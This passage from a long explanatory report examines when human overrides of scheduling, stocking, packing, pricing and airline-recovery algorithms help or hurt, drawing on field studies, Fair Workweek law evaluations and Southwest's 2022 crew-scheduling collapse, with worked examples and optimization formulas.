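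The 5.1% is an average over all 19 stores, including any that changed little. Adjusting for how closely the stores followed the practices raises the estimated gain to 16.4%. The usual adjustment divides the average effect by the difference in adherence between the treatment and control stores. If the researchers used it, 5.1 ÷ 16.4 implies a difference of about 31 percentage points. The 16.4% is less reliable because it depends on the assumption that the experiment helped stores only through the practices it measured. The 5.1% doesn't require that assumption and is a better guide to what a chain might gain by asking its managers to try the practices.

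Employees sold more in the stores with better schedules. They turned a larger share of visitors into customers and sold higher-priced items. One manager said an employee who worked every Tuesday knew which promotional signs to put up without being told. The labor savings came from better attendance, not from cutting scheduled hours. When fewer people were late, colleagues had less need to stay on or skip breaks to cover for them. Another manager said employees had previously been unsure what time they worked the next day, but now had only two possible afternoon start times to remember.

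The experiment can't show that stability alone produced the gain. Soon's *What Happened When a Retailer Randomized Stable Scheduling?*, from a website about scheduling, reports that head office paid for extra staff hours at 13 of the 19 treatment stores. Some of the added sales may therefore have come from those hours, although total labor fell. Employees' hours also became only modestly more consistent from week to week, which makes it less likely that consistency explains the whole effect. According to the article, the control stores already had better schedules than many retailers offer, so a chain with very erratic schedules could have more to gain.

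A study of a restaurant chain by Masoud Kamalahmadi and colleagues found that relying less on schedules set in real time would raise expected profit by up to 1% (*New research shows unpredictable work schedules impact restaurant revenue*, 2021). This can't be compared directly with Gap's 5.1%, which measures productivity. But both studies suggest that last-minute flexibility costs employers more than a labor budget shows.

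### Fair Workweek laws

Since San Francisco acted in 2015, eight other cities and counties and the state of Oregon have adopted Fair Workweek laws, which usually require employers to give 14 days' notice of a schedule and to pay workers extra for later changes. *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026) reports that in surveys between 2023 and 2025, 59% of US service workers regularly had less than two weeks' notice, and 63% had had the timing of a shift changed.

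Los Angeles's law took effect in April 2023 and covers retailers with at least 300 employees worldwide. An employer that moves a shift within the 14 days owes the employee an hour's pay, and one that cuts hours owes half the pay for the hours lost. In the objective above, the law sets *v* at about an hour's pay. At the city's July 2023 minimum wage of $16.78, moving the 12 shifts in the example would cost about $201, more than twice what the better fit is worth.

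But the law charges employers only for late changes. The tool in Kwon and Raman's seven chains usually produces schedules three to four weeks ahead. If it moves the same 12 shifts before the 14-day deadline, the employer owes nothing. The law should therefore give employees more notice without making their schedules more consistent from week to week, and Kwon and Raman found that it did. Average notice rose by 8.6% in one version of their analysis and by 1.31 days per shift in another. Start times and hours became no more consistent.

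Surveys of workers also show that notice improved. Each survey result in the table compares covered workers with similar workers elsewhere, before and after the law. The survey results are based on counts of workers, not counts of shifts as in the chains' records.

| Place | Data | Share with at least two weeks' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Survey of workers | Up 11 percentage points |
| Five cities and states together | Survey of workers | Up 13 points |
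| Los Angeles | Survey of workers | Up 18 points |
| Los Angeles | Schedules of seven chains | From 50.1% to 65.2% of shifts |

The two Los Angeles results come from different kinds of data, so their agreement is reassuring. Schneider and Harknett helped run all three surveys, so their review is not an independent check on those surveys.

None of the seven chains changed its algorithm, forecasting method or scheduling horizon in response to the law, so the improvement in notice must have come mainly from managers making fewer late changes or making them earlier. In one part of Kwon and Raman's analysis, a store with twice as many edits gave about 1.3 fewer days of notice, other things being equal, which is about as much as the law added. Some of this link arises because they count notice from a shift's last edit. An override that slightly improves staffing can still leave an employee with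 less time to plan.

The Los Angeles data have other limits. Only 175 of the 21,000 stores in the sample were in the city, and the minimum wage rose there three months after the law took effect. Kwon and Raman checked an earlier rise and found no effect on notice, which makes wages an unlikely explanation. They could not see whether employers paid for late changes. Kwon has disclosed consulting fees from some of the retailers' suppliers, but none from the retailers.

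Schneider and Harknett conclude that there is no conclusive evidence for critics' prediction that the laws would reduce hours and jobs. Kwon and Raman found no evidence of shorter hours, less hiring, higher turnover or more part-time work in Los Angeles. But some of the studies that Schneider and Harknett review disagree. One estimates that laws in four places increased part-time work by 9 percentage points and reduced full-time work. Another finds that Oregon's law had no overall effect on employment in shops, but raised it for men and lowered it for women. Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, in *Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.* (2026), found that the laws' effects on schedules differed widely between places, which they take as a sign that local enforcement matters.

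### What 280 million shifts show about turnover

If stability had the same value everywhere, a chain could choose one *v* and leave the rest to the optimizer. Borja Apaolaza, Santiago Gallino and Caleb Kwon tested this idea on a much larger scale in a 2025 working paper, *What Makes Scheduling "Responsible"?*, with data on 280 million shifts across 20 US retailers. The shifts belonged to 1.3 million employees, and on average only 52% of a retailer's employees stayed for a full year (Gallino and Apaolaza, *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, 2026).

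Retailers that gave two to three weeks' notice lost about 5% of their employees a month, compared with 7% to 8% at those that gave less than a week. If every employee had the same chance of leaving each month, after a year the first group would still have about 54% of its employees and the second 37% to 42%. But of two retailers that gave around 12 days' notice, one lost nearly twice as many employees as the other.

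The researchers described each employee's schedule with 166 variables, covering consistency, notice, fatigue, fairness, and how often managers granted requests for changes. They then used LASSO regression to find the variables that best predicted who would leave. In its basic form, this method chooses a weight β for each variable:

```
minimize   Σ (actual outcome − predicted outcome)²  +  λ × Σ |β(j)|     summed over employees, then over variables j
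```

The second sum penalizes every weight, so the method sets a weight to zero unless the variable improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer variables.

The surviving variables differed between workforces. Short rest between shifts mattered most in busy grocery and convenience stores, while fairness and consistency mattered more in fashion and cosmetics, where employees rely on commissions and regular clients. Part-time and newer employees responded more to short rests and unstable start times, while longer-serving employees responded more to whether colleagues were treated better. Scheduling had almost no relation to turnover at two of the retailers.

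LASSO finds variables that predict departures but don't necessarily cause them, so Gallino and Apaolaza are too generous in calling the method a "truth detector". For example, a badly run store might have both late schedules and an unpleasant manager, and employees might leave because of the manager. When two variables usually occur together, such as short notice and irregular start times, LASSO can keep one and drop the other almost by chance. This may explain some of the differences between regions. Gallino and Apaolaza recommend trying a change in a few stores first, and they know of no company that has fully adopted their approach.

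Their results still weaken the case for using a single objective across a whole chain. A convenience store might need a strict rule on rest, and a cosmetics shop a fairer division of the good shifts. Managers also know things about their employees that aren't in the scheduling data. Gallino and Apaolaza give the example of an employee with short rests, who may be volunteering for extra hours or may be working more than they want to. Only the second case calls for an override, but the records look the same in both.

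### When the override serves the manager

The same freedom lets managers change schedules for worse reasons. Lynn, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Management*, interviewed 38 people about scheduling software and Fair Workweek laws, including seven managers, 13 workers and eight regulators. One worker wanted a busy shift that started in two hours, so he went to the manager's office and asked for it. About 15 people had already applied through the software, but the manager approved his request because he was standing there.

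This may have been sensible, since the manager needed someone quickly and could see that this person was available. It was also unfair to the 15 people who had used the proper channel. The store had the same number of staff either way, so the problem would not show up in its sales or labor costs.

Managers also have financial reasons to change schedules. A worker advocate told Lynn and colleagues that managers cut labor costs to improve their performance statistics and their own pay. If head office judges managers on labor cost alone, a manager can look better by removing a shift, even if the store loses more in sales than it saves in wages. Executives would see the saving immediately but might never connect the lost sales with the missing shift.

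Asking managers to record their reasons does not solve this. One regulator had seen systems where managers picked the reason for a schedule change from a list and chose one that meant the employer owed no extra pay. Another said some managers told employees not to rely on the schedule they had received in advance. The posted schedule would then show two weeks' notice, although the employees had learned their real hours much later. The interviews show that these things happen but not how often, because the sample was 38 people recruited partly through social media and personal contacts.

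The design of the software can encourage the same behavior. One regulator helped a vendor build a screen for employees who had stayed late and were owed extra pay. The vendor first showed them an option to give up the money, and only those who declined saw an option to accept it. An employee in a hurry could easily agree to the first option, and the record would show that they had consented.

To find biased overrides, a chain has to look at who gains and loses from them. Gallino and Apaolaza's fairness measures do part of this by showing which employees get less notice, worse shifts or fewer approved requests than colleagues in the same store. Suppose a manager regularly moves closing shifts from two friends to two new employees. Every hour still has enough staff, and the override rate may be quite low, but the new employees' share of closing shifts will keep rising. Comparing the software's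 proposed schedule with the final one would show whether the optimizer or the manager assigned them those shifts.

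## Spare parts, packing and price cuts: field studies of when overriding helps

Override records alone rarely show whether the overrides helped. A car-parts retailer got better evidence by randomly assigning stores to follow either its software or its merchants, the staff who decide what the stores stock. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that the merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77%.

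### Products the software would have removed

The retailer's tool flagged poorly selling products for removal from particular stores, and merchants could keep them. *A Behavioral Study of Assortment Planning* (Vorotyntseva and Honhon, 2026) reports that merchants overrode about half of the tool's decisions. The experiment covered 4,397 products and 2,815 stores. For each product, the tool's decision applied in a random 15% of the stores concerned, and the merchants' decision applied in the rest.

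Overrides raised profit on growth-stage products, whose sales were still rising, and lowered it on mature and declining ones. The typical gain on a growth product was about three times the typical loss on one of the others. Since overrides lost money overall, growth products must have made up only about a tenth of the cases. At that rate, ten of every 100 overrides would each gain three units of profit and the other 90 would each lose one, for a net loss of 60 units. If merchants could override only on growth products, the company would gain 30 units.

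A growth product has a short sales history, or one that understates future demand. A merchant may know that many cars of a certain model will soon reach the age at which a part wears out. For a mature product, past sales probably reflect most of what the merchant knows. But the experiment tested only one kind of override and does not show what happens when merchants drop a product that the tool would keep.

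### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggested that the retailer's buyers could choose which products to stock and let the algorithm use those choices to allocate inventory to stores. The buyers' private information would then inform the calculation rather than replace it.

In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, merchants could change the demand forecast, and an algorithm then calculated stock levels from the revised figure. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that profitability was 4.92% higher than with no human intervention. The earlier experiment, which found a loss, involved a different decision, so the two results don't prove that changing inputs is better than changing outputs.

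The later experiment involved 24 merchants and 17,476 products. The 10% of products with the highest gross margin (units sold times margin per unit) produced about two-thirds of the gain, and the top 20% produced 97%. Adjustments reduced profit on some low-margin products, perhaps because merchants took less care with them. Human judgment again helped most with the 521 growth products, where adjustments cut the average squared forecast error by 61%. Adjustments hardly changed the error for established products.

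Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, also derive a condition for when an adjustment makes a forecast more accurate. Let ε be the algorithm's error, its forecast minus actual demand, and let η be the merchant's change to the forecast. Leaving aside any constant bias, the spread of the new errors is:

```
Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 · Cov(ε, η)
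so the change helps only if     Cov(ε, η) < −½ · Var(η)
```

This means when a merchant raises a forecast by ten units, the forecast must have been too low by more than five on average for the change to improve accuracy. In the experiment, Var(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so the original forecast was off by almost nine units for every ten that merchants changed it. But a merchant with real information can still make a forecast worse by changing it more than twice as much as the information justifies.

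Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, also found that the benefit of human judgment depends on how a company combines it with the algorithm. Their method of using planners' judgments to train the forecasting model was more accurate than letting planners adjust the model's output.

### Boxes that packers reject

Packers at Alibaba's warehouses get instructions from software on which box to use and in what order to pack the items. The instructions are designed to fill each box as fully as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so slowed packing.

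They identify two reasons packers override the software. Sometimes packers have a better solution because they have information the software lacks, for instance that an item folds. In other cases, packers can't or don't want to carry out a complicated arrangement, so they use a bigger box.

Sun and colleagues changed the algorithm to allow for this behavior. They used machine learning to predict when packers would switch to a larger box, then had the software prescribe a larger box for those packages from the start. In a large field experiment, they randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

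Packers have less reason to look for a larger box when they already have one, so the time saved is the better measure of success. Over all packages, the saving was probably under 1%. If packers switched boxes for 29.5% of targeted packages but departed from instructions for only 5.8% of all packages, then targeted packages made up at most about a fifth of the total.

Larger boxes also cost more, although WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) reports that the time saved outweighs the extra cost. Suppose a larger box costs an extra two cents, and a packer who rejects the smaller one wastes eight cents' worth of time before using the larger one anyway. If packers reject the smaller box with probability *r*, prescribing it adds an expected cost of 10*r* cents, while prescribing the larger one always adds two cents. The larger box is the better choice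 once *r* exceeds 20%. An algorithm that ignores packers' behavior will always prescribe the smaller box, because it treats *r* as zero.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) make a more general argument for this approach in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, pointing out that designers often focus on predicting outcomes without modeling how a recommendation will change what people do. But designing around departures from instructions works best when people are avoiding an instruction that is hard to follow. If packers depart because they have a better solution, the company should find out what they know.

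### Price cuts at Zara

The fashion retailer Zara tried to change its managers' behavior instead. At the end of each season, a manager in each country sets weekly clearance prices. Before Zara introduced pricing software, managers usually cut a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale, or to merge two price categories so they had fewer decisions to make. The software searched for the prices that would maximize revenue, even if some stock remained unsold. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

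Zara therefore expected managers to follow the recommendations voluntarily, especially because their pay rose with revenue. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied seven clearance sales from 2010 to 2013. Their data contain 374,366 pricing observations on 20 groups of women's clothing, from 56 countries at first and 84 by the end. In the first sale, managers responded to the recommendations as follows.

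| | Zara's own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

The managers were still using their old rule. The software's median recommended price cut was zero, while the managers' median cut was 19.9%. At Zara's own stores, managers were 0.9 percentage points more likely to depart from the software's recommendations for each extra week that the stock would last.

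Workload had opposite effects on the two groups of managers. Each additional price category made managers of Zara's own stores 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the software's recommendations and franchise managers 1.5 points less likely, though the evidence for franchises is weaker. So a heavier workload can push people back to an old habit or toward accepting whatever the software recommends.

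In 2011, Zara began showing managers the measure its software was maximizing, which was clearance revenue as a share of the initial stock's full-price value. This made no significant difference to how often they followed the software. A year later, Zara added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, and franchise managers' rate of following the software rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers of Zara's own stores. Managers seem to have found the measure useful only once they had something to compare it with.

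Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so this was not a randomized experiment. The franchise managers who had followed the software least raised their rate of following it by 15.3 points, while those who had followed it most lowered theirs by 4.7. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because managers with an unusually low or high rate in one period tend to move back toward the average in the next. Revenue also improved by 2013, but the study doesn't isolate how much came from following the software. The 2008 pilot is still the best evidence that following it helps.

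### Algorithm aversion and the AI label

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people give up on a good algorithm after seeing it err. They later found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its answers even slightly. In their review of the research, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca add that aversion grows with uncertainty, but that in some settings people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, even when the algorithm is wrong.

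Aversion does harm because even good forecasting software is sometimes badly wrong, and people then stop using it. Suppose the software's demand forecast is wrong in 20 weeks out of 100 and a manager's own forecast is wrong in 30. A manager who gives up on the software after its first bad week will make about ten more mistakes in every 100 weeks than one who keeps using it. People also reject recommendations for other reasons. Zara's managers were attached to an old rule, and many packers wanted a box that was easier to fill.

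Too little deference is as real a problem as too much. Some pilots in the flight-planning experiments accepted a poor route, but car-parts managers rejected many good recommendations. Jen Choi and three colleagues studied one product category at a retailer that supplies nearly half a million parts, of which an average store can stock about 25,000. They report in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* that managers overrode 48% of the model's stocking recommendations. About four in five of those overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. Managers made the right decision 53% of the time. If the model was right whenever they wrongly overrode it, they would have been right about 80% of the time by always following it.

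People reacted more strongly to errors from AI forecasts than to errors from traditional ones, both in two laboratory experiments by McKinley, Brau and Aloysius and in about 575,000 field observations from a retailer that replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. The type of algorithm had no significant effect by itself in the laboratory, but the retailer's planners made larger adjustments to AI forecasts overall. The laboratory result is better evidence about the effect of the AI label, because the retailer's planners were also getting used to a new system. In both settings, people responded to improvements in the algorithm's performance, so their distrust was not fixed.

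*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment on store ordering, found a less encouraging pattern, which it calls a "compliance trap". Managers followed the algorithm least when it was most precise, and more when demand was hard to forecast and their own judgment would have been most valuable. This is probably because people feel confident on easy tasks, which are often easy for the algorithm too.

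### Information, noise and recent errors

The overrides that helped in Choi's study were for new products and uncertain demand, where a manager may have information the software lacks. But managers were only slightly more likely to override the software for new products. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise a 48% override rate to about 50%.

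In the same study, sales managers and other generalists made better overrides than specialists in inventory planning, according to AICPA & CIMA's *AI or human decisions* (2024). The quality of overrides depended on access to local information, such as what independent store owners knew, and not on seniority or length of service.

McKinley and colleagues advise planners to step in only when they know of a special event that isn't in the system's data, such as a supplier's strike. Planners also have to know which factors the system already includes. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes a study of 30 million forecasts at a European grocer, where planners adjusted about 5% and improved only half of those. They tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts that were already in the AI's forecast.

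*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) reports that, across six studies with about 147,000 forecasts, planners' adjustments improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while large downward ones usually helped. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

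According to Fildes and Goodwin, planners also adjust a forecast when the previous one was far off. The condition from the spare-parts experiment shows when this is a mistake. Suppose a planner corrects each forecast by the full amount of the last error. If errors in successive weeks are unrelated, the correction only adds noise, which doubles the variance of the error and makes the typical error 41% larger. A full correction helps only if the correlation between one week's error and the next is above one half, as might happen when a new competitor has permanently taken some of the store's customers.

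*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) complicates the advice to override when demand is uncertain. In its field experiment with demand forecasts for about 1,888 retail products, human intervention helped most with long horizons and low uncertainty, and was least likely to help with short horizons and high uncertainty. The results may differ from Choi's because uncertainty leaves room for judgment without giving managers any information to base it on. A manager can ask store owners how much of a new car part they expect to sell, but has nothing to add when demand is about to jump for reasons nobody can foresee.

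### Pressure and incentives

A manager with good information may still make a bad override to satisfy someone else. Choi and colleagues compared the parts retailer's own stores with independent ones, whose owners watched their cash more closely and saw the model as a ploy to sell them stock. Managers overrode the model equally often for both, but 37% of their overrides for independent stores reduced stock, compared with 7% for company stores. These reductions often kept stores from stocking products that would have sold.

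Grocery managers have the opposite incentive. A 2026 report by the nonprofit ReFED found that store performance measures penalize empty shelves much more than spoilage, so managers override ordering software and buy too much (The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*). Suppose a manager's performance review treats a missing crate as four times as bad as a spoiled one. The manager then does best by ordering enough to meet demand on 80% of days (4 ÷ (4 + 1)). If both cost the company the same amount, the best order for the company would meet demand on only 50% of days. Changing the review would remove this difference, but better forecasts or training wouldn't.

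Self-interested overrides can be hard to distinguish from well-informed ones. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that Amazon warehouse managers repeatedly overrode a new staffing system, particularly when it seemed to leave their own areas with too few people. Managers said it sometimes recommended cutting staff after a brief slowdown (Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*). They may have been right to object to those cuts, but a manager who holds on to workers also keeps them from areas that may need them more.

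### Why a network crisis is different

Researchers could test overrides on spare parts store by store because keeping a part in one store has little effect on sales in another. In a crew schedule, one assignment limits the others. In the four-flight example, giving one crew the cheapest pairing forces the other crew onto the most expensive. An airline can't test overrides by randomizing individual flights, because an override on one flight would affect others in the comparison group. It would have to compare whole days or replay past disruptions in a simulator.

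People have trouble making choices that affect one another, even with practice. Vorotyntseva and Honhon had online participants choose which of seven products to sell in a simulated market over 25 rounds. Each added product drew some customers away from the others. Participants tended to choose too many products when the best number was two and too few when it was six, which suggests that they were drawn toward the middle of the range. A crew scheduler faces far more combinations and may have only minutes.

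Revilla and colleagues found human intervention least likely to help when the horizon is short and uncertainty is high, as they are in a storm. But crew records were wrong at both Southwest and Delta, so a scheduler who had just spoken to a stranded pilot had information the software lacked, much like a merchant with private information about a new part.

The scheduler's best use of that information may be to correct the pilot's record and run the solver again. An assignment made by hand can leave another flight without a crew, whereas the solver can work out how a corrected record affects the whole schedule. Merchants in the spare-parts experiment did something similar when they changed the forecast and left the calculation to the algorithm. Southwest's schedulers tried to correct the records during the 2022 collapse, but new cancellations made the records outdated faster than staff could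 update them.

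## How airlines recover: Southwest's reset and newer recovery software

On Monday, December 26, 2022, Southwest stopped trying to save its schedule and decided to cancel about two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. This left far fewer flights that could go wrong, and by Friday, December 30, it was flying close to its normal timetable.

### Why a smaller schedule was easier to repair

Until then, late cancellations had kept causing more of them. Suppose each one leaves *k* later flights without a crew, and spare crews cover a share *s* of those. Each late cancellation then causes *R* more on average, and *C* initial cancellations grow to a total of:

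```
R = k · (1 − s)
total = C / (1 − R)     if R is below 1
```

With *k* at two and 100 initial cancellations, the totals are:

| Gaps that spare crews cover | R | Total cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.4 | 167 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 500 |
| 50% or fewer | 1 or more | Keeps growing |

A large cut to the schedule raises *s*. An airline that needs 1,000 crews for its full schedule but can locate only 600 has none to spare. If it flies a third of its flights, it needs about 333 crews and has 267 left to fill gaps, rest or travel back to base. Schedulers also have fewer assignments to make, and those assignments stay valid longer because fewer flights change after crews have been told.

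In a reset, the airline cancels many flights that it could have operated. If Southwest had about 4,000 flights a day scheduled, cutting two-thirds of them for three days cancelled about 8,000 flights, nearly half of all those cancelled during the collapse. A smaller cut on December 22 or 23, when schedulers still knew where most crews were, might have led to far fewer cancellations overall.

### The union's objection

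The pilots' union objected to how Southwest chose which flights to cancel. Murray (2023), in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, testified that the airline "cut with an axe", cancelling any flight it considered uncrewed without requiring dispatchers to consider where crews were. According to Murray, this separated crews from the aircraft they were due to work next and created more deadheading, often later in the day than the original duty. Southwest could not assign some deadheading pilots to operate the flights they were riding on, which would have saved those flights.

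Suppose a crew is due to fly from Denver to Phoenix and then from Phoenix to Oakland. Canceling only the Oakland flight strands the crew in Phoenix, while canceling both keeps them in Denver, where they can rest. An airline that cuts its schedule one flight at a time can't account for this difference. During the collapse, more than 350 pilots finished an assignment away from their base and had to get home on their own, though Murray does not separate those the cut stranded from those the storm had already stranded.

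Murray also testified that very few of the cancelled flights lacked a captain and a first officer when Southwest cancelled them. This seems to conflict with the claim that the airline was cancelling uncrewed flights. Both could be true if the flights had pilots but no flight attendants, whom Murray's count leaves out, or if the records listed pilots who were actually in another city.

The second possibility weakens the objection. To cut flights with crews in mind, Southwest needed accurate crew positions, and by December 26 it did not have them. The union's method would have worked better four days earlier, but by the 26th the crude cut may have been the only kind available.

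### The review, the penalty and the upgrades

Southwest's final summary is the public account of what it learned from the collapse and from Oliver Wyman's outside review. Murray welcomed the review but wanted the union's experts to take part, and thought a one-hour debriefing of the union's president would not be enough. The union also asked Congress to find out why Southwest had not carried out the recommendations of earlier reviews and to get a firm date for fixing the crew scheduling technology.

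In a December 2023 order, the Transportation Department fined Southwest $140 million, with $35 million due in cash. The department credited the rest against compensation for passengers, mostly future vouchers worth at least $75 for people who arrive three or more hours late for reasons within the airline's control. The vouchers give Southwest a reason to avoid long delays, but the order dealt with the treatment of passengers and set no rules for scheduling crews. Murray cites an estimate of $820 million for the total cost of the collapse, so lost business and refunds were a far stronger incentive than the fine, as they were at IndiGo.

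The main software change was an update to the GE crew optimizer, which Southwest says lets the program work through a backlog of late cancellations. The update would not locate the airline's crews, and it would not by itself ensure that the aircraft and crew tools keep the same flights. The best test would be to replay the records of December 21 to 26, errors included, through the updated program.

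Southwest's record in later disruptions is encouraging but proves little about the update. In July 2024 it escaped the CrowdStrike outage because it did not use CrowdStrike's software. In November 2025, when a government shutdown left US airports short of air traffic controllers, Airways reported that Southwest was less affected than American, Delta and United, but airlines knew about many of the flight cuts in advance. A winter storm on January 25, 2026, was closer to the conditions of 2022. Fortune (2026) reported over 1,200 cancellations that day at both Southwest and Delta, more than 1,400 at American and 860 at United. One day's count doesn't measure how quickly an airline recovered, and a high count may even mean that the airline had learned to cancel early.

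### Planning aircraft, crews and passengers together

On the night of the cut, Andrew Watterson, the chief operating officer, told employees that Southwest wanted a solver that could match crews with aircraft quickly and accurately. Joint recovery software is meant to do this. For each disrupted flight, it determines at the same time whether the flight operates, when it leaves, which aircraft and crew it uses, and how its passengers travel if it is canceled.

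The set-partitioning model extends to this problem. As before, x(p) is 1 if the airline uses pilot pairing p, and a(p,f) is 1 if that pairing includes flight f. Similarly, y(r) and b(r,f) describe aircraft routes, and w(g) and d(g,f) describe flight attendants' pairings. The new variable z(f) is 1 if the airline cancels flight f.

```
minimize     cost of aircraft routes + cost of crew pairings
             + cost of cancellations + cost of rebooking passengers

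subject to   Σ b(r,f) · y(r) + z(f) = 1             an aircraft, or a cancellation
             Σ a(p,f) · x(p) + z(f) = 1             pilots, or a cancellation
             Σ d(g,f) · w(g) + z(f) = 1             flight attendants, or a cancellation
             passengers on f  ≤  seats(f) · (1 − z(f))
             for every flight f
```

The model represents delays as extra copies of a flight with later departure times, and the solver may pick at most one copy. Because z(f) appears in every line, the aircraft plan can't keep a flight that the crew plan has dropped. This prevents the contradiction Murray described between Southwest's two tools.

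A small invented case shows what this is worth. Two aircraft are available for four flights, and each can fly only one of them.

| Flight | Passengers | Pilots available | Flight attendants available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | Yes | No |
| B | 170 | No | Yes |
| C | 150 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 140 | Yes | Yes |

A tool that considers only aircraft and passengers keeps A and B, the two fullest flights, but neither can leave. The best workable plan is C and D, with 290 passengers, which a joint model finds at once. The aircraft tool ranks that plan last of the six possible pairs because it has the fewest passengers booked, so a controller who kept asking for the next-best plan would reject five others before reaching it. If crew control needed ten minutes to check each of those, that would take 50 minutes, and some of the crews might no longer be legal.

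Planning aircraft, crews and passengers together is difficult because the choices multiply. If a disruption leaves 50 reasonable aircraft plans, 200 crew plans and 20 ways to rebook passengers, a planner who settles each in turn compares 270 options, while one who considers them together faces 200,000 combinations. Solvers don't examine the combinations one by one, but the combined problem still grows much faster than its parts.

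A joint model also needs a single objective, so someone has to decide how many missed connections are worth one night of pilot overtime. In many airlines, different departments are responsible for the two. A bad record in one department's data can also distort every department's plan, and a joint plan is even harder for a person to check than a crew plan alone. Better integration should reduce contradictory plans, but it may lead people to defer more to the plans they get.

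### Stopping the solver in time

Recovery solvers rarely have time to prove that they have found the best plan. Many therefore keep the best workable plan found so far, along with a lower limit on what any plan could cost. If the current plan costs $1 million and no plan can cost less than $950,000, continuing can save at most 5%, and a controller can reasonably stop the search.

Local search starts from an existing plan, tries small changes such as swapping two crews, and keeps those that help. One 2025 paper applies it to fleet and crew recovery. Users can stop the search at any time and still get a plan, though it may miss a better one that differs in many places. Designers also shrink the problem, for example by including only the aircraft and crews that the disruption has affected, leaving flights that depart within the hour unchanged, or planning today in detail and tomorrow roughly.

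Sometimes no plan can cover every flight. A model that requires full coverage then returns nothing, while one that allows uncovered flights at a penalty returns a partial plan and a list of those flights. Controllers can release the partial plan and work on the list by hand. A manual fix may take a crew the solver has already assigned, so staff have to enter each fix before running the solver again.

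How long to wait for a solver depends on how fast conditions are changing. Suppose a solver covers 90% of flights after two minutes, 96% after ten and 98% after twenty, and that each assignment has a fixed chance per minute of becoming impossible while the solver runs.

| Time allowed | Flights covered in the plan | Still covered at 0.2% a minute | Still covered at 3% a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
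| 2 minutes | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| 10 minutes | 96% | 94% | 71% |
| 20 minutes | 98% | 94% | 53% |

The airline gains by waiting ten minutes for a plan on a calm day, but it should take the two-minute plan in a fast-moving storm. Rodrigues and colleagues found that controllers under pressure tend to take the first workable plan. These figures suggest that this habit can be sensible if the plan really is workable.

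### What vendors sold and announced in 2026

GE, which supplied Southwest's crew optimizer, now sells what it calls a network recovery solver. CAPA's *GE Aerospace staff data scientist* reports a conference talk in July 2026 in which Evan Edwards of GE said three major US airlines use it to replan after large numbers of cancellations. Edwards said it takes in crew, flight and hotel data. Hotel data would have mattered at Southwest in 2022. But these are a supplier's claims about its own product, and CAPA's report does not name the three airlines or give results.

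SITA, an aviation technology company, agreed in October 2026 to buy Flightscape, CAE's airline operations software business, for $500 million. Airways Magazine reports that Flightscape's products cover flight planning, crew management, operations control and ground operations, and that SITA says more than 90 airlines use them daily. The sale still needs regulators' approval and should close in the first half of 2027. Owning these programs might make it easier to keep them working from the same plan, but it does not make them a joint solver, since they can share data and still make decisions one after another.

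Other companies sell tools for the work around a parked aircraft. In *Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn't cut it anymore* (Lin, 2026), Javier Vidal, the head of one such company, Moonware, says ground crews often receive tasks based on scheduled arrival times, so a late aircraft and an early one can need the same worker at once. Vidal, whose company profits from solving such problems, also says that crews may not know which jobs on an aircraft are already done during a large disruption. This problem is much like that of an outdated crew record. A recovery plan that leaves out fueling and baggage can meet the legal limits on crew work and still run late.

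None of these announcements includes the most important evidence about deference, which is how often controllers accept, edit or reject a proposed plan and how those plans turned out. The account of controllers by Rodrigues and colleagues is not fully independent of vendors either. An airline could collect better evidence cheaply by saving each proposed plan with the one staff carried out, and recording the time and reason for every change. It could then replay the disruption in a simulator to see which plan would have worked better. Zara and the car-parts retailer learned about their managers' overrides from similar records.

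### The nationwide ground stop of November 13, 2026

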